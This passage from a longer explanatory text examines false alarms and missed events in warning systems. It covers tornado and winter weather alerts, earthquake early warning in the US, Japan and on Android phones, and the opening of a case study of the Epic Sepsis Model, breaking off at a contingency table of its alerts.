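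In surveys, researchers can ask people how accurate they think local warnings are and whether they took shelter, and then compare the answers with the warning record for their county. But people may misremember what they did, or wrongly predict what they would do in a hypothetical emergency.

Tornado researchers have drawn different lessons from *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), a study by Ripberger and colleagues of perceived inaccuracy in tornado warning systems. Brooks and Correia cite it when they list loss of trust among the possible consequences of a warning error. Holiday and colleagues, who include Brooks, cite it for the view that false alarms probably do not lead to mistrust of the NWS. The two readings are compatible if trust depends on how accurate people believe the warnings to be, and if that belief only loosely follows the official record. Brooks and Correia likewise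 remark that perceptions of performance are complex and not necessarily related to the official measures. In that case, a lower official false alarm ratio might do little to increase trust.

The finding that false alarms probably do not cause mistrust is harder to reconcile with Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures. Perhaps people still trust the agency but wait for confirmation, such as seeing the storm, before they shelter. Or the extra deaths may have another cause that is common where false alarms are common. The NWS cannot tell which explanation is right from its own records, since Bewley and colleagues found that it has no data on how the public responds to its warnings. The 2012 change would have been a good opportunity to collect some, because the false alarm ratio fell across the country within a year or two. Comparing casualties before and after the change is a weaker test because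 detection fell at the same time, so any lives saved by greater trust would be hard to separate from lives lost for lack of a warning.

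## How the wording and levels of weather warnings are understood

Most people receive a weather warning as a few words or a colour. The forecaster estimates how likely the storm is and how much harm it could do, but someone who sees "winter weather advisory" on a phone has to guess both from the label. People who misread it may prepare for the wrong thing, even if the forecaster chose the threshold well.

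### Watch, warning and advisory

American forecasters issue watches and warnings for many hazards besides tornadoes, and they also issue advisories. An advisory means that the coming weather will cause trouble but does not directly threaten life or property. The three terms therefore convey both certainty and seriousness, since a watch is less certain than a warning and an advisory is less serious.

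In 2017 and 2018 the National Weather Service surveyed the public about these terms for nine kinds of hazard and received nearly 8,600 responses. *Support for the Hazard Simplification Project Phase V* (2019), by the consultancy Eastern Research Group, gives the full results for one of the winter surveys, in which respondents matched each term to one of three meanings.

| Term | Storm possible, may threaten life or property | Storm certain, may threaten life or property | Storm certain, no direct threat |
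|---|---|---|---|
| Winter storm watch | 70.6% (correct) | 18.6% | 10.8% |
| Winter storm warning | 43.9% | 43.1% (correct) | 13.0% |
| Winter weather advisory | 60.6% | 24.9% | 14.5% (correct) |

With random guessing, a third of the answers for each term would have been correct. Only 14.5% were right about the advisory, so most people had a wrong definition in mind, usually that of a watch. Some of the 70.6% who were right about the watch probably did not know the term either. "Possible" was the most popular answer for all three terms, and anyone who believes that every winter alert means "a storm may come" would have got the watch right.

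The survey counted "certain" as the correct meaning of a winter storm warning. But about 70% of tornado warnings are false alarms, so people who have been through several have some reason to take "warning" to mean "possible". Across all the hazards, the public understood tornado warnings and flash flood warnings best, at about 70% and 67% correct, and advisories worst.

The everyday meanings of "watch" and "warning" also cause confusion. In a conference presentation, Jacks, Horvitz and colleagues reported that some people think of a warning as a mere heads-up, like the one a police officer gives instead of a fine, while "watch" reminds them of "watch out!" and so seems more urgent. The words also sound alike. The National Weather Service's *Final Report of Social Science Research for Phase I* quotes a member of the public in Silver Spring who had perhaps once known the difference between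 the three terms but had forgotten it.

### The Hazard Simplification project

The National Weather Service formally started its Hazard Simplification project in 2014 to deal with this confusion. The 2017–2018 survey also tested four sets of replacement terms by how well each term prompted the right response, which ranged from doing nothing, to preparing, to taking shelter. No set did best at every level. "Notice" was the best replacement for "watch". "Alert", "level orange warning" and plain "warning" all did better than "advisory", and "level red warning" did best at the level of today's warnings. Headlines that began with "possible" and ended with "conditions" never did better than the existing terms.

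People's response to a term also depended on the term before it. "Alert" worked well in place of "advisory" when people saw it alone, but respondents who went from an alert to a warning did not increase their precautions as they should have. Respondents were more likely to act on the warning if a "notice" had come first. A strong word at a low level can evidently weaken the response to the level above it, so an agency has to test its labels as a sequence.

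Between autumn 2018 and spring 2019 the agency presented two proposals to focus groups totalling about 400 people, mostly forecasters, emergency managers, broadcasters, mariners and other professional users. They generally rejected colours in warning names. They said that radio listeners might hear "warning" and miss the "orange", and that a Midwesterner used to red warnings for snow might not take a red hurricane warning seriously on holiday in Florida. This contradicts the survey, where coloured warnings had done well. But the survey asked members of the public what they would do, while the focus groups asked for opinions, mostly from people who knew the old terms and would have had to retrain. Eastern Research Group also acknowledges that the agency's staff were in the room and that the colours always came first.

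Like the survey respondents, the groups wanted to keep the advisory level but didn't much like the word. Some participants doubted that new words would achieve anything and told the agency to "fix the engine, not the paint", the engine being the meteorological criteria for issuing alerts. In an earlier survey of nearly 4,500 organisations, about 30% had the agency's terms written into their policies or statutes. "Advisory" was the least entrenched of the three terms, and so the easiest to remove.

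National Weather Service leadership decided in November 2020 to replace the "advisory" headline with plain language, according to the agency's slides. The agency will also drop "special weather statement", another label for lesser hazards, but will keep watches and warnings as they are. A snow advisory would become a line that starts with "SNOW" and mentions hazardous travel and the hours affected. The agency's *Hazard Simplification Project* question-and-answer sheet lists some exceptions, such as the small craft advisory, which will become a warning because the conditions it covers threaten lives.

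The National Weather Service reports that 86% of participants in its webinars for partner organisations supported the change, as did 77% of forecasters but only 55% of some 80,000 members of the public. The agency explains in its slides that some people thought it meant to stop all hazard alerts, which would be an example of the misunderstanding under study. It also describes 55% as notably positive for such a large sample, but a larger sample only makes the figure more precise, and 55% is still a narrow majority.

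The National Weather Service has repeatedly delayed the change. Its first announcement, *NWS Advances Major Changes to Hazard Messaging Headlines*, gave 2024 as the earliest date, and a later question-and-answer sheet gave 2025, with a promise of six months' notice. The change does not seem to have happened yet. In September 2026, the agency's *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026) still referred to watches, warnings and advisories as current products. In the same statement, the agency asked for comments on abandoning the coding format planned for the new headlines, so some of the technical work may need redoing.

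Smaller changes have gone ahead. In October 2024 the National Weather Service renamed wind chill watches and warnings as extreme cold watches and warnings, as reported in WYDaily's *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold* (2024). Severe thunderstorm warnings now carry a label for the expected damage. The highest label, "destructive", requires winds of 80 miles per hour or hail at least 2.75 inches across, according to the magazine Safety+Health. Only that label sets off an alert on nearby phones. In *Service Change Notice 26-52* (2026), the Service planned to let forecasters write "particularly dangerous situation" in blizzard and ice storm warnings from about 1 October 2026. Such additions help people pick out the worst storms, but only if forecasters use them rarely. The focus groups had the same concern about extending the "emergency" level, which then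 existed only for tornadoes and flash floods.

### One colour for two quantities

An impact-based warning describes what the weather may do, such as block roads or cut off power, and not just how much snow or wind to expect. The UK Met Office issues these warnings in yellow, amber and red. Forecasters choose the colour from a grid, with the likelihood of the weather along one side and its impact along the other. A red warning requires both to be high. Yellow covers a wide range, including weather that is likely but minor and weather that is unlikely but severe.

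Suppose a driver sees a yellow snow warning and can postpone a trip for £50. The figures in this example are invented, but they show how much the driver can't tell from the colour alone.

| | Likely but minor | Unlikely but severe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the impact | 80% | 10% |
| Driver's loss if it happens | £40 (a delay) | £2,000 (a night stranded and a damaged car) |
| Average loss from driving anyway | £32 | £200 |
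| Cheaper choice | Drive | Postpone |

The driver should ignore the first warning and heed the second, even though both are yellow and the first is eight times as likely to come true. The Met Office publishes each warning's position in the grid and describes the expected impacts, but a driver who looks only at the colour sees neither.

The double meaning also complicates any count of false alarms. Suppose a perfectly reliable forecaster issues ten yellow warnings for likely minor impacts and ten for unlikely severe ones. The expected impact will follow about eight of the first ten and one of the second. The false alarm ratio is 20% for the minor warnings, 90% for the severe ones and 55% overall. If the forecaster became more willing to warn of unlikely severe impacts, the overall ratio would rise with no loss of skill. Anyone who takes yellow to mean "likely" would also conclude that the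 forecaster exaggerates.

The American survey gives some reason to doubt that people work out which kind of yellow warning they are looking at. An advisory is the less serious kind of alert and a watch is the less certain kind. In the survey, 61% of respondents gave the advisory the meaning of the watch, even though the two have different names, and both kinds of yellow warning have the same name. This evidence is indirect, because the survey was about words rather than colours and its respondents were American rather than British.

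### Canada's tornado tag

In Canada, forecasters can add the sentence "Remember, severe thunderstorms can produce tornadoes" to a severe thunderstorm warning. The Northern Tornadoes Project calls this a tornado tag. In 2022, forecasters put it in 1,660 severe thunderstorm warnings, or 43% of the total. The project says they use such tags far more often than tornadoes occur.

The percentage alone puts a limit on how informative the tag can be. By Bayes' theorem, the tag multiplies the probability of a tornado by

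share of tornadic storms that carry the tag ÷ share of all storms that carry it.

The numerator cannot exceed 1 and the denominator is 0.43, so the tag can multiply the probability of a tornado by at most 2.3, even if forecasters add it for every storm that goes on to produce one. There were about 3,900 severe thunderstorm warnings in 2022. If about 90 of them preceded a tornado, roughly the number of tornadoes Canada recorded per year in 2023 and 2024, the average chance of a tornado was 2.3% per warning, and the tag could have raised it to at most 5.4%. At least 94 of every 100 tags would then have been false alarms.

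Whether the tag is used too often depends on what people should do when they see it. A chance of about one in twenty is enough reason to watch the sky or charge a phone. It is probably too small to justify sheltering in the basement each time, at least for people who would shelter only for the one-in-seven chance in the American example above. The tag doesn't mention either response. Its wording is also true of severe thunderstorms in general, so readers cannot tell whether the forecaster has seen something worrying in this storm. AI developers' statements that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability raise a similar problem. The American damage labels avoid this problem by tying each word to a stated wind speed or hail size.

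### What "possible" and "likely" mean to different people

"Can produce" is a verbal probability, like "possible", "likely" and "a slight chance". Forecasters like these phrases because they do not suggest more precision than the forecast has. But *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) notes, in reviewing the research, that people's interpretations of them differ widely and depend on the context. Readers have to supply a number themselves, and may base it on how common the event usually is, how bad it would be or how they use the phrase in everyday conversation.

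Such differences lead to different actions. Suppose a forecaster uses "possible" to mean 20%, but one resident takes it to mean 10% and another takes it to mean 50%. If both residents have a cost-loss ratio of 30%, only the second will take precautions, and doing so is against their own interest because the forecast probability is below 30%. The second resident will also expect the event to happen after half of these alerts, when it happens after only one in five, so they will remember a run of false alarms even though the forecaster was accurate.

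One remedy is to define the words, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Bolton and Katok cite a 2012 finding by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues that readers interpret the panel's terms more consistently when the range of probabilities appears next to them. A definition in a separate table is less useful because the reader has to look it up.

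### Experiments with a stated probability

If words are ambiguous, a forecaster could give the probability as a number instead. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared this with issuing fewer false alarms, another way to keep people's trust. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes an experiment of the same design in detail.

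The participants were 388 psychology students at the University of Washington, and LeClerc analyzed the data from 354 of them. Each played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a night when it froze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. It froze on 18 of the nights. All the participants saw a temperature forecast, and all but a control group also received a recommendation on whether to salt. LeClerc varied the probability of freezing at which the program recommended salting. The last two columns below are calculated from his counts.

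| Threshold for recommending salt | Nights it recommended salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

As with tornado warnings, a higher threshold reduced detection much more than it improved the false alarm ratio. Half of the groups that received recommendations also saw the probability of freezing each night. LeClerc scored every decision by its average cost given that probability, so that lucky guesses did not improve the score.

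| Threshold for recommending salt | Recommendation only | Recommendation and probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | $1,042 | $997 |

The control group, which received no recommendation, averaged $1,084. Advice from a very cautious program therefore did not help people who received it without the probability. Showing the probability saved about $50 a night on average, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. The effects on attitudes were smaller. Average trust in the forecasts rose from 2.5 to 2.7 on a six-point scale, and participants followed the recommendations slightly more often.

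Reducing false alarms helped less. LeClerc and Joslyn conclude that very high and very low false alarm ratios both led to worse decisions, but that a slight reduction made no significant difference to decisions or compliance. This counts against the suggestion, from Roulston and Smith's model, that a higher threshold can increase trust enough to make up for its extra misses. In the dissertation, trust did increase with the threshold, but compliance was lower at 40%, where trust was highest, than at 20% or 30%. People seem to have approved of a program that rarely advised salting, and then often salted without its advice, which was sensible because it missed most of the freezes.

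Students who saw the probability still spent an average of $1,002 a night, about the same as the $1,000 they would have spent by salting every night. Always following the program with the 20% threshold would have cost $920. LeClerc excluded the few students who did salt every night from the analysis. In an earlier version of the task, participants stopped following the recommendations after an average of three nights, and explaining how the program worked out its advice made no difference.

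Bolton and Katok compared numbers with recommendations more directly. In their main study, 240 students at American universities played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The chance of the loss changed each round and averaged 50%. For half the players the precaution cost 75 tokens, so without a forecast it was better to take the risk, and a forecast was useful mainly for showing when to pay. This resembles a public warning, which is meant to make people interrupt what they would normally do. The table shows how often these players made the better choice.

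| | No forecast | Recommendation | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds when the precaution was worthwhile | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Rounds when it was not | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |

A recommendation was slightly better at getting people to carry on as usual, but a probability was much better at getting them to change course. The pattern was the same among players whose precaution cost only 25 tokens and who normally did better to pay for it. Of these players, 94% skipped the precaution when they saw a probability that justified skipping it, compared with 68% when they saw only a recommendation to skip it.

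The difference seems to come from the cry-wolf effect. In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds that a player would follow a new call to change course. The reduction was about 5% for players who could see the probability and about 9% for those who saw only a recommendation. An unqualified recommendation sounds certain, so a failure seems to discredit it, whereas a forecast of a 70% chance of a loss allows for no loss three times in ten. Their definition of a false alarm is broader than usual because it includes losses that struck after the forecast had favoured taking the risk, so the effect is one of forecast errors in general.

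Bolton and Katok tested whether explaining the reasoning behind a recommendation made it more credible. Half of another 118 students read how the recommendation followed from the cost, the loss and the probability. This explanation did not work as well as giving the probability itself.

### Numbers for the public

LeClerc cites surveys in which people understood that forecasts were uncertain even when the forecast was a single figure. Leaving out the probability therefore makes them guess it. The usual objection to publishing probabilities, that most people cannot use them, does have some basis. LeClerc also reviews decades of research on people's errors with probability, including the tendency to gamble when every option looks like a loss. A warning presents that kind of choice, between a certain loss from taking a precaution and a possible larger loss from not taking it.

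In both sets of experiments, giving people the probability improved their decisions, and combining it with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. A probability also suits people whose losses from a false alarm or a missed event differ. A hospital and a hiker may need to act at different probabilities, in which case one recommendation cannot be right for both. People who would rather not think about percentages can still follow the recommendation.

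Numerical probabilities were easier to use in both games than they are in real weather. The players were students who made dozens of decisions, saw the result each time and faced moderate probabilities, such as the 8% to 51% chances of freezing in LeClerc's game. Bolton and Katok's probabilities were also exactly right, because the computer used them to draw the outcome. A household may face a serious evacuation order only a few times in a lifetime, and it cannot be sure that a forecaster's 30% is accurate.

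The players had a little money at stake, whereas people answering the National Weather Service's survey only had to say what they would do. The survey can show which words people understand and which seem to call for action, but not whether they would take shelter. In real emergencies, many people do not act on even the strongest warnings. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned of "certain death", and LeClerc cites a report that 40% of residents did not comply with mandatory evacuation orders. There was no comparison group, so compliance might have been even lower without the phrase. LeClerc also cites a 1991 analysis of hurricane evacuations, which concluded that most people who leave unnecessarily will leave again in a later emergency. That fits poorly with the fear of false alarms behind the 2012 change in tornado warnings, although leaving ahead of a hurricane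 and sheltering from a tornado are different decisions.

Numerical probabilities may be least useful for rare disasters. LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat a probability close to zero as no risk. In the earlier tornado example, a family might take shelter if told there is a 30% chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area, but go back to bed if told there is a one-in-2,000 chance of damage to their own house. An agency that publishes a probability therefore also has to state which event it refers to.

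## Earthquake early warning

An earthquake alert arrives seconds before the shaking, or too late, so recipients have no time to weigh a probability, whereas people who receive a tornado warning usually have a few minutes to look outside or check the radar. The operator of an earthquake warning system has to decide in advance how much expected shaking justifies an alert, and has no time to check each alert before it goes out.

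### From the first waves to the alert

Seismologists cannot predict earthquakes, so early warning starts only after a fault has begun to break. The rupture sends out P-waves, which travel at about 6 km per second and usually do little damage, and stronger S-waves, which travel at about 3.5 km per second. Sensors close to the rupture detect the P-waves and transmit their readings almost instantly. Software works out the earthquake's location from when the waves reached each sensor, and estimates its magnitude, or overall size, from the strength of the waves. A ground motion model, fitted to past earthquakes, then estimates the shaking in each place from the magnitude and distance. If the estimated shaking in a place is above the threshold, the system alerts the phones there.

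The proxy is the predicted shaking. The prediction is based on measurements made elsewhere and improves as more data arrive, but waiting for more data shortens the warning. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that Google's Android phone network issued its first alert 8 seconds after a magnitude 6.2 earthquake began in Türkiye in April 2025. S-waves travel about 28 km in that time, so people closer than that would have had no advance warning, while people 70 km away would have had about 12 seconds. Waiting another five seconds for data would have extended the zone without warning to about 45 km and cut the warning at 70 km to 7 seconds.

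The early estimate can be badly wrong, partly because a large rupture takes time to grow and may at first look like a smaller one. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) calculates that, for a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 km away, an error of half a magnitude unit either way can put the predicted peak acceleration anywhere from under 4% to over 10% of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. The paper then examines how well alerts would perform without such errors.

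### Why a perfect estimate still misses strong shaking

Minson and colleagues imagined a system that receives an earthquake's final magnitude and extent the moment it begins, and whose ground motion model is right on average. Even then, the shaking at a given place typically differs from the prediction by a factor of two, because earthquakes of the same magnitude vary in energy and the waves pass through different rock and soil.

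Because small earthquakes are so common, this scatter leads to missed alerts. Earthquakes one magnitude unit smaller are about ten times as common, but their expected shaking is only halved. Suppose a magnitude 7 earthquake at some distance is expected to produce shaking of 20% of *g*, and someone wants an alert for any shaking above that level. For every such earthquake, there are about ten of magnitude 6 at the same distance, each expected to produce 10%, and about a hundred of magnitude 5, each expected to produce 5%. With a factor-of-two scatter, about 16% of the magnitude 6 earthquakes and 2.3% of the magnitude 5 ones will still exceed 20%. Earthquakes that would not trigger an alert therefore produce roughly four cases of strong shaking, compared with half a case from the magnitude 7.

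The researchers ran this comparison on 10 million simulated earthquakes across California, counting shaking above 20% of *g* as damaging. The table shows the results at different alert thresholds. Its last two columns give the share of preventable loss that the alerts would avoid for users with cost-loss ratios of 1/100 and 1/5. Some entries are calculated from the published figures.

| Alert when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Predicted shaking (% of *g*) | Damaging shaking detected | False alarm ratio | Loss avoided, cost-loss ratio 1/100 | Loss avoided, cost-loss ratio 1/5 |
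|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6 | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 20 | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 8.2 | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 6.4 | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

An alert threshold set at the level that does damage, as in the 50% row, misses 72% of the damaging shaking. To catch most of it, the system must send alerts for predicted shaking less than half as strong, and most of those alerts will be false. Simulations for San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield gave similar proportions of hits, misses and false alarms, so the result does not depend much on where the faults are.

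The formula behind the last two columns is the cost-loss rule in another form. With *H* as the probability of detection, the share of loss avoided is

*H* × (1 − (*C/L*) ÷ share of alerts that are true).

People who follow the standard advice to "drop, cover and hold on" under a sturdy table lose a few seconds and almost nothing else, and it could save them from a falling bookcase. They are like the user with a ratio of 1/100 and benefit from a very low threshold. The 1/5 ratio comes from Minson and colleagues' example of a printer who loses $200 by stopping the presses and $1,000 if they jam. The printer does best near the 10% row and gains almost nothing at 5%. For a factory whose shutdown costs half as much as the damage, even the 10% row would be worse than having no alerts. The researchers doubt that early warning suits nuclear power plants, where they estimate that an emergency shutdown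 costs more than $250 million.

Stopping a train delays everyone on board, but a derailment could kill many of them, so a railway may have a low cost-loss ratio. In PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, Minson gave slowing a train as an example of a worthwhile precaution. According to the article, people who want a good chance of being warned of two damaging earthquakes in a decade would have to accept about four false warnings.

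In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found that low thresholds also give people more warning time on average, and that users who wait for a prediction of strong shaking are less likely to get the alert in time.

The argument for low thresholds is strong as long as people respond with a quick, low-risk action such as crouching under a table. But after two earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) described videos of people rushing outside when their phones sounded. Running outside may still be the better choice where buildings are likely to collapse, but it makes false alarms more disruptive and dangerous, because running down a staircase takes longer than crouching under a table and people can fall. *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019) cautions that knowledge of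 how people respond to alerts often rests on anecdotes, and that the choice of threshold has to take unwanted responses into account.

### One feed, several thresholds

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert for California, Oregon and Washington, and its alerts reach the public through phone apps, phone operating systems and the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts. When public alerts reached all three states in 2021, apps used a threshold of magnitude 4.5 and intensity III, and Wireless Emergency Alerts used a threshold of magnitude 5 and intensity IV. Intensity, on the Modified Mercalli scale of I to XII, describes the shaking in one place, so a single earthquake has many intensities. Both thresholds are far below the level at which buildings suffer damage, as Minson and colleagues recommend.

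Google's detection system sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more. It sends a quiet "BeAware" notice for expected intensities of 3 to 4, and a "TakeAction" alert, which fills the screen and plays a loud sound, for 5 and above. The two levels let Google inform people about light shaking without waking them.

Japan sets its public threshold higher. The Japan Meteorological Agency, whose intensity scale runs from 0 to 7, issues a warning when it predicts shaking of at least "5-lower" in any location. The warning covers every district with a predicted intensity of 4 or more. Since 2023 the agency has also warned of strong long-period motion, the slow swaying that affects tall buildings.

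The same Japanese system also sends "forecasts" to railways, companies and app makers, who decide for themselves when to act. From February 2018 to January 2019 it issued 910 forecasts but only 15 public warnings, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会 技術部会（第９回）資料* (2019), a set of papers for its technical panel. Some users had accepted much weaker evidence than the public warning requires. In August 2016 data from one station produced a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake, which reached the public through smartphone apps and disrupted some railways, according to the agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の利活用の進展と課題*. Acting on data from a single station gives a railway a few more seconds to respond, at the risk of stopping trains because of one faulty instrument.

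The false alarm ratio of Japan's public warnings depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. Of the 15 warnings that year, 11 preceded shaking of at least intensity 5-lower, and the agency issued no warning for two other earthquakes that reached that level. The probability of detection was therefore 85%, and the false alarm ratio was 27% if the other four warnings count as false. The agency singles out only the one warning after which no place reached intensity 4, which would make the ratio 7%. By that looser standard, a warning in October 2018 was correct, although eight of the ten districts it covered had an intensity of 2 or less. *緊急地震速報（警報）の10年をふり返り今後の課題と改善の方向を考える* (Takano, 2018) applies the stricter standard to the first ten years and finds that 86 of 186 warned earthquakes, or 46%, never reached 5-lower.

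Better measurements can make warnings both faster and more accurate. In tests on 31 offshore earthquakes, data from seafloor sensors made the agency's first report 6.5 seconds earlier on average. The data would also have prevented the excessive warning of October 2018. In March 2018 the agency added a method that predicts shaking from the shaking already measured nearby, without first estimating a magnitude. It sped up six of the next 14 public warnings, and four of those six would not have gone out under the older methods. Three of those four earthquakes reached intensity 5-lower. However, the method overestimates shaking near the centre of small, shallow earthquakes, so it has increased overestimates even though it has reduced underestimates.

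### False alerts in Japan, Nevada and Brazil

On 5 January 2018 a magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck Toyama, on Japan's west coast. About three seconds later a magnitude 4.5 earthquake struck off Ibaraki, some 400 km away on the east coast. The warning software treated them as one event. It moved the estimated location to Ibaraki but kept the readings from two stations near Toyama. An earthquake off Ibaraki would have to be very large to shake Toyama that hard, so the software estimated a magnitude of 6.4, about 700 times the energy of the actual Ibaraki earthquake. Phones sounded alarms across the Tokyo region. *Earthquake warnings leave Kanto jolted* (The Japan Times, 2018) reported that the predicted shaking did not occur there.

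The Japan Meteorological Agency traced the error to a rule meant to prevent misses. To avoid having no magnitude estimate, the software used any reading that might belong to the same earthquake. But the shaking near Toyama had begun more than 30 seconds before waves from Ibaraki could have arrived. The agency changed the software to reject readings that arrive impossibly early, and to keep earthquakes separate once its most discriminating method had identified them as separate. It also stopped later estimates from replacing a reliable location unless the later estimate had a larger magnitude, an exception that again favours a false alarm over a miss. When the agency reran the 2018 data with these changes and the same alert threshold, the system issued no public warning.

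On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. A letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) complained that notifications had reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area. ShakeAlert requires readings from at least four sensors, as a USGS scientist explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. That rule protects against a single faulty instrument, but not against a fault that several stations share. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three of the five stations involved gave false readings because of the same communications failure. The other two false readings came from a broken seismometer and from local noise at an urban station.

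Staff removed the earthquake from the USGS website after checking the data, but the alerts had already gone out. In January 2026 the agency was still working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers. A higher shaking threshold would have sent the alert to fewer distant residents but would not have stopped it, because the falsely detected earthquake was large. Minson and colleagues' calculations leave out this drawback of low thresholds, since their ideal system never detects an earthquake that isn't there. The drawback seems small so far. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that this was the first time the system had delivered an alert when there was no earthquake, although earlier alerts had reached more people than they should have.

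Google has explained much less about its false alerts in Brazil. At about 2:20 a.m. on 14 February 2025, Android phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro warned of earthquakes 55 km off the coast at Ubatuba. Brazil's seismographs recorded nothing, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). In a statement that 9to5Google printed, Google said only that its system had detected phone signals near the São Paulo coast and triggered an alert. Bonggolto reported in *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure* that the company then switched off the alerts throughout Brazil while it investigated. Google does not appear to have published the cause or a lasting fix. Damaging earthquakes are rare in Brazil, so a short time without alerts probably carried little risk.

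### How Android users rate the alerts

An Android phone that is lying still can detect shaking with its accelerometer, the sensor that rotates the screen. One phone is unreliable, so Google's servers look for many phones in an area that shake at about the same time. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on three years of operation. The system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and issued alerts for about 60 of those earthquakes, sending about 18 million alerts a month in total. Of the people who received an alert and gave feedback, 85% felt shaking. The alert reached 36% before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards.

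Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* adds that only three of the 1,279 alerts up to March 2024 were false. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. The false alarm ratio is therefore 0.2% if a false alarm is an alert with no earthquake, but about 15% if it is an alert whose recipient felt no shaking. The ratio would be far higher if every alert without damage counted as false, because Google sends alerts for light shaking by design.

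Of more than 1.5 million people who answered the survey attached to Google's alerts, 85% called the alert "very helpful", as did 79% of those who had felt no shaking. If 15% of these respondents also felt nothing, the figure for people who did feel shaking was about 86%, only seven points higher. This is evidence against the cry-wolf worry, at least for alerts about real earthquakes. Someone who feels nothing but then reads about an earthquake 100 km away has good reason to think the system works. The survey is much weaker evidence about alerts like the one in Brazil.

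It also measures approval soon after an alert rather than the response to the next one. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, a study of the April 2025 earthquake in Türkiye, comes closer to measuring that response. It found that recipients were very likely to take cover or warn others, and that timely alerts increased their trust in future ones. But the system did unusually well that day, with 99% of its alerts correct by the study's measure, so recipients had few false alarms to react to.

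The survey omits people who should have received an alert but did not, as a Google scientist acknowledged in the Harvard EPS interview. Before the deadly earthquakes in Türkiye in February 2023, Google sent 500,000 of its weaker BeAware alerts when it should have sent 10 million TakeAction alerts, according to Android Authority's *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake* (2025). One cause, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*, was that the BeAware alerts made phones vibrate, which corrupted the readings the system depended on. Google says it has fixed this.

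A better test of the cry-wolf effect would measure how many people switch off the alerts in their phone settings. Google could compare how many do so after an alert followed by strong shaking, one followed by no shaking, and one for an earthquake that never happened.

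## A hospital sepsis predictor, and the alarms that watch such models

Hospital software logs whether a doctor or nurse acts on an alert or dismisses it, and the patient's record later shows whether the harm occurred. Researchers can therefore study both how accurate the alerts are and how staff respond to them. Several teams have done this for a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing.

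### What the Epic Sepsis Model learned to predict

Epic Systems, an American company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version is a logistic regression that gives each item from a patient's record a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and displays an alert when it reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

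Developers train such a model on past cases labeled as sepsis or not, with a time of onset for each sepsis case. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss cases. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or billed would have been labeled as not having it.

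The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders an antibiotic, the order can push the score over the threshold and trigger an alert. In a simple count this alert is a hit, even though the doctor had already recognised the danger.

### The 2021 study at Michigan

In June 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an independent evaluation of the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, using the hospital's threshold of 6 and a definition of sepsis close to the one government agencies use. Their published counts can be arranged in the same kind of table as Finley's tornado forecasts.

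| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 hits | 6,128 false alarms | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 misses | 29,775 correct silences | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

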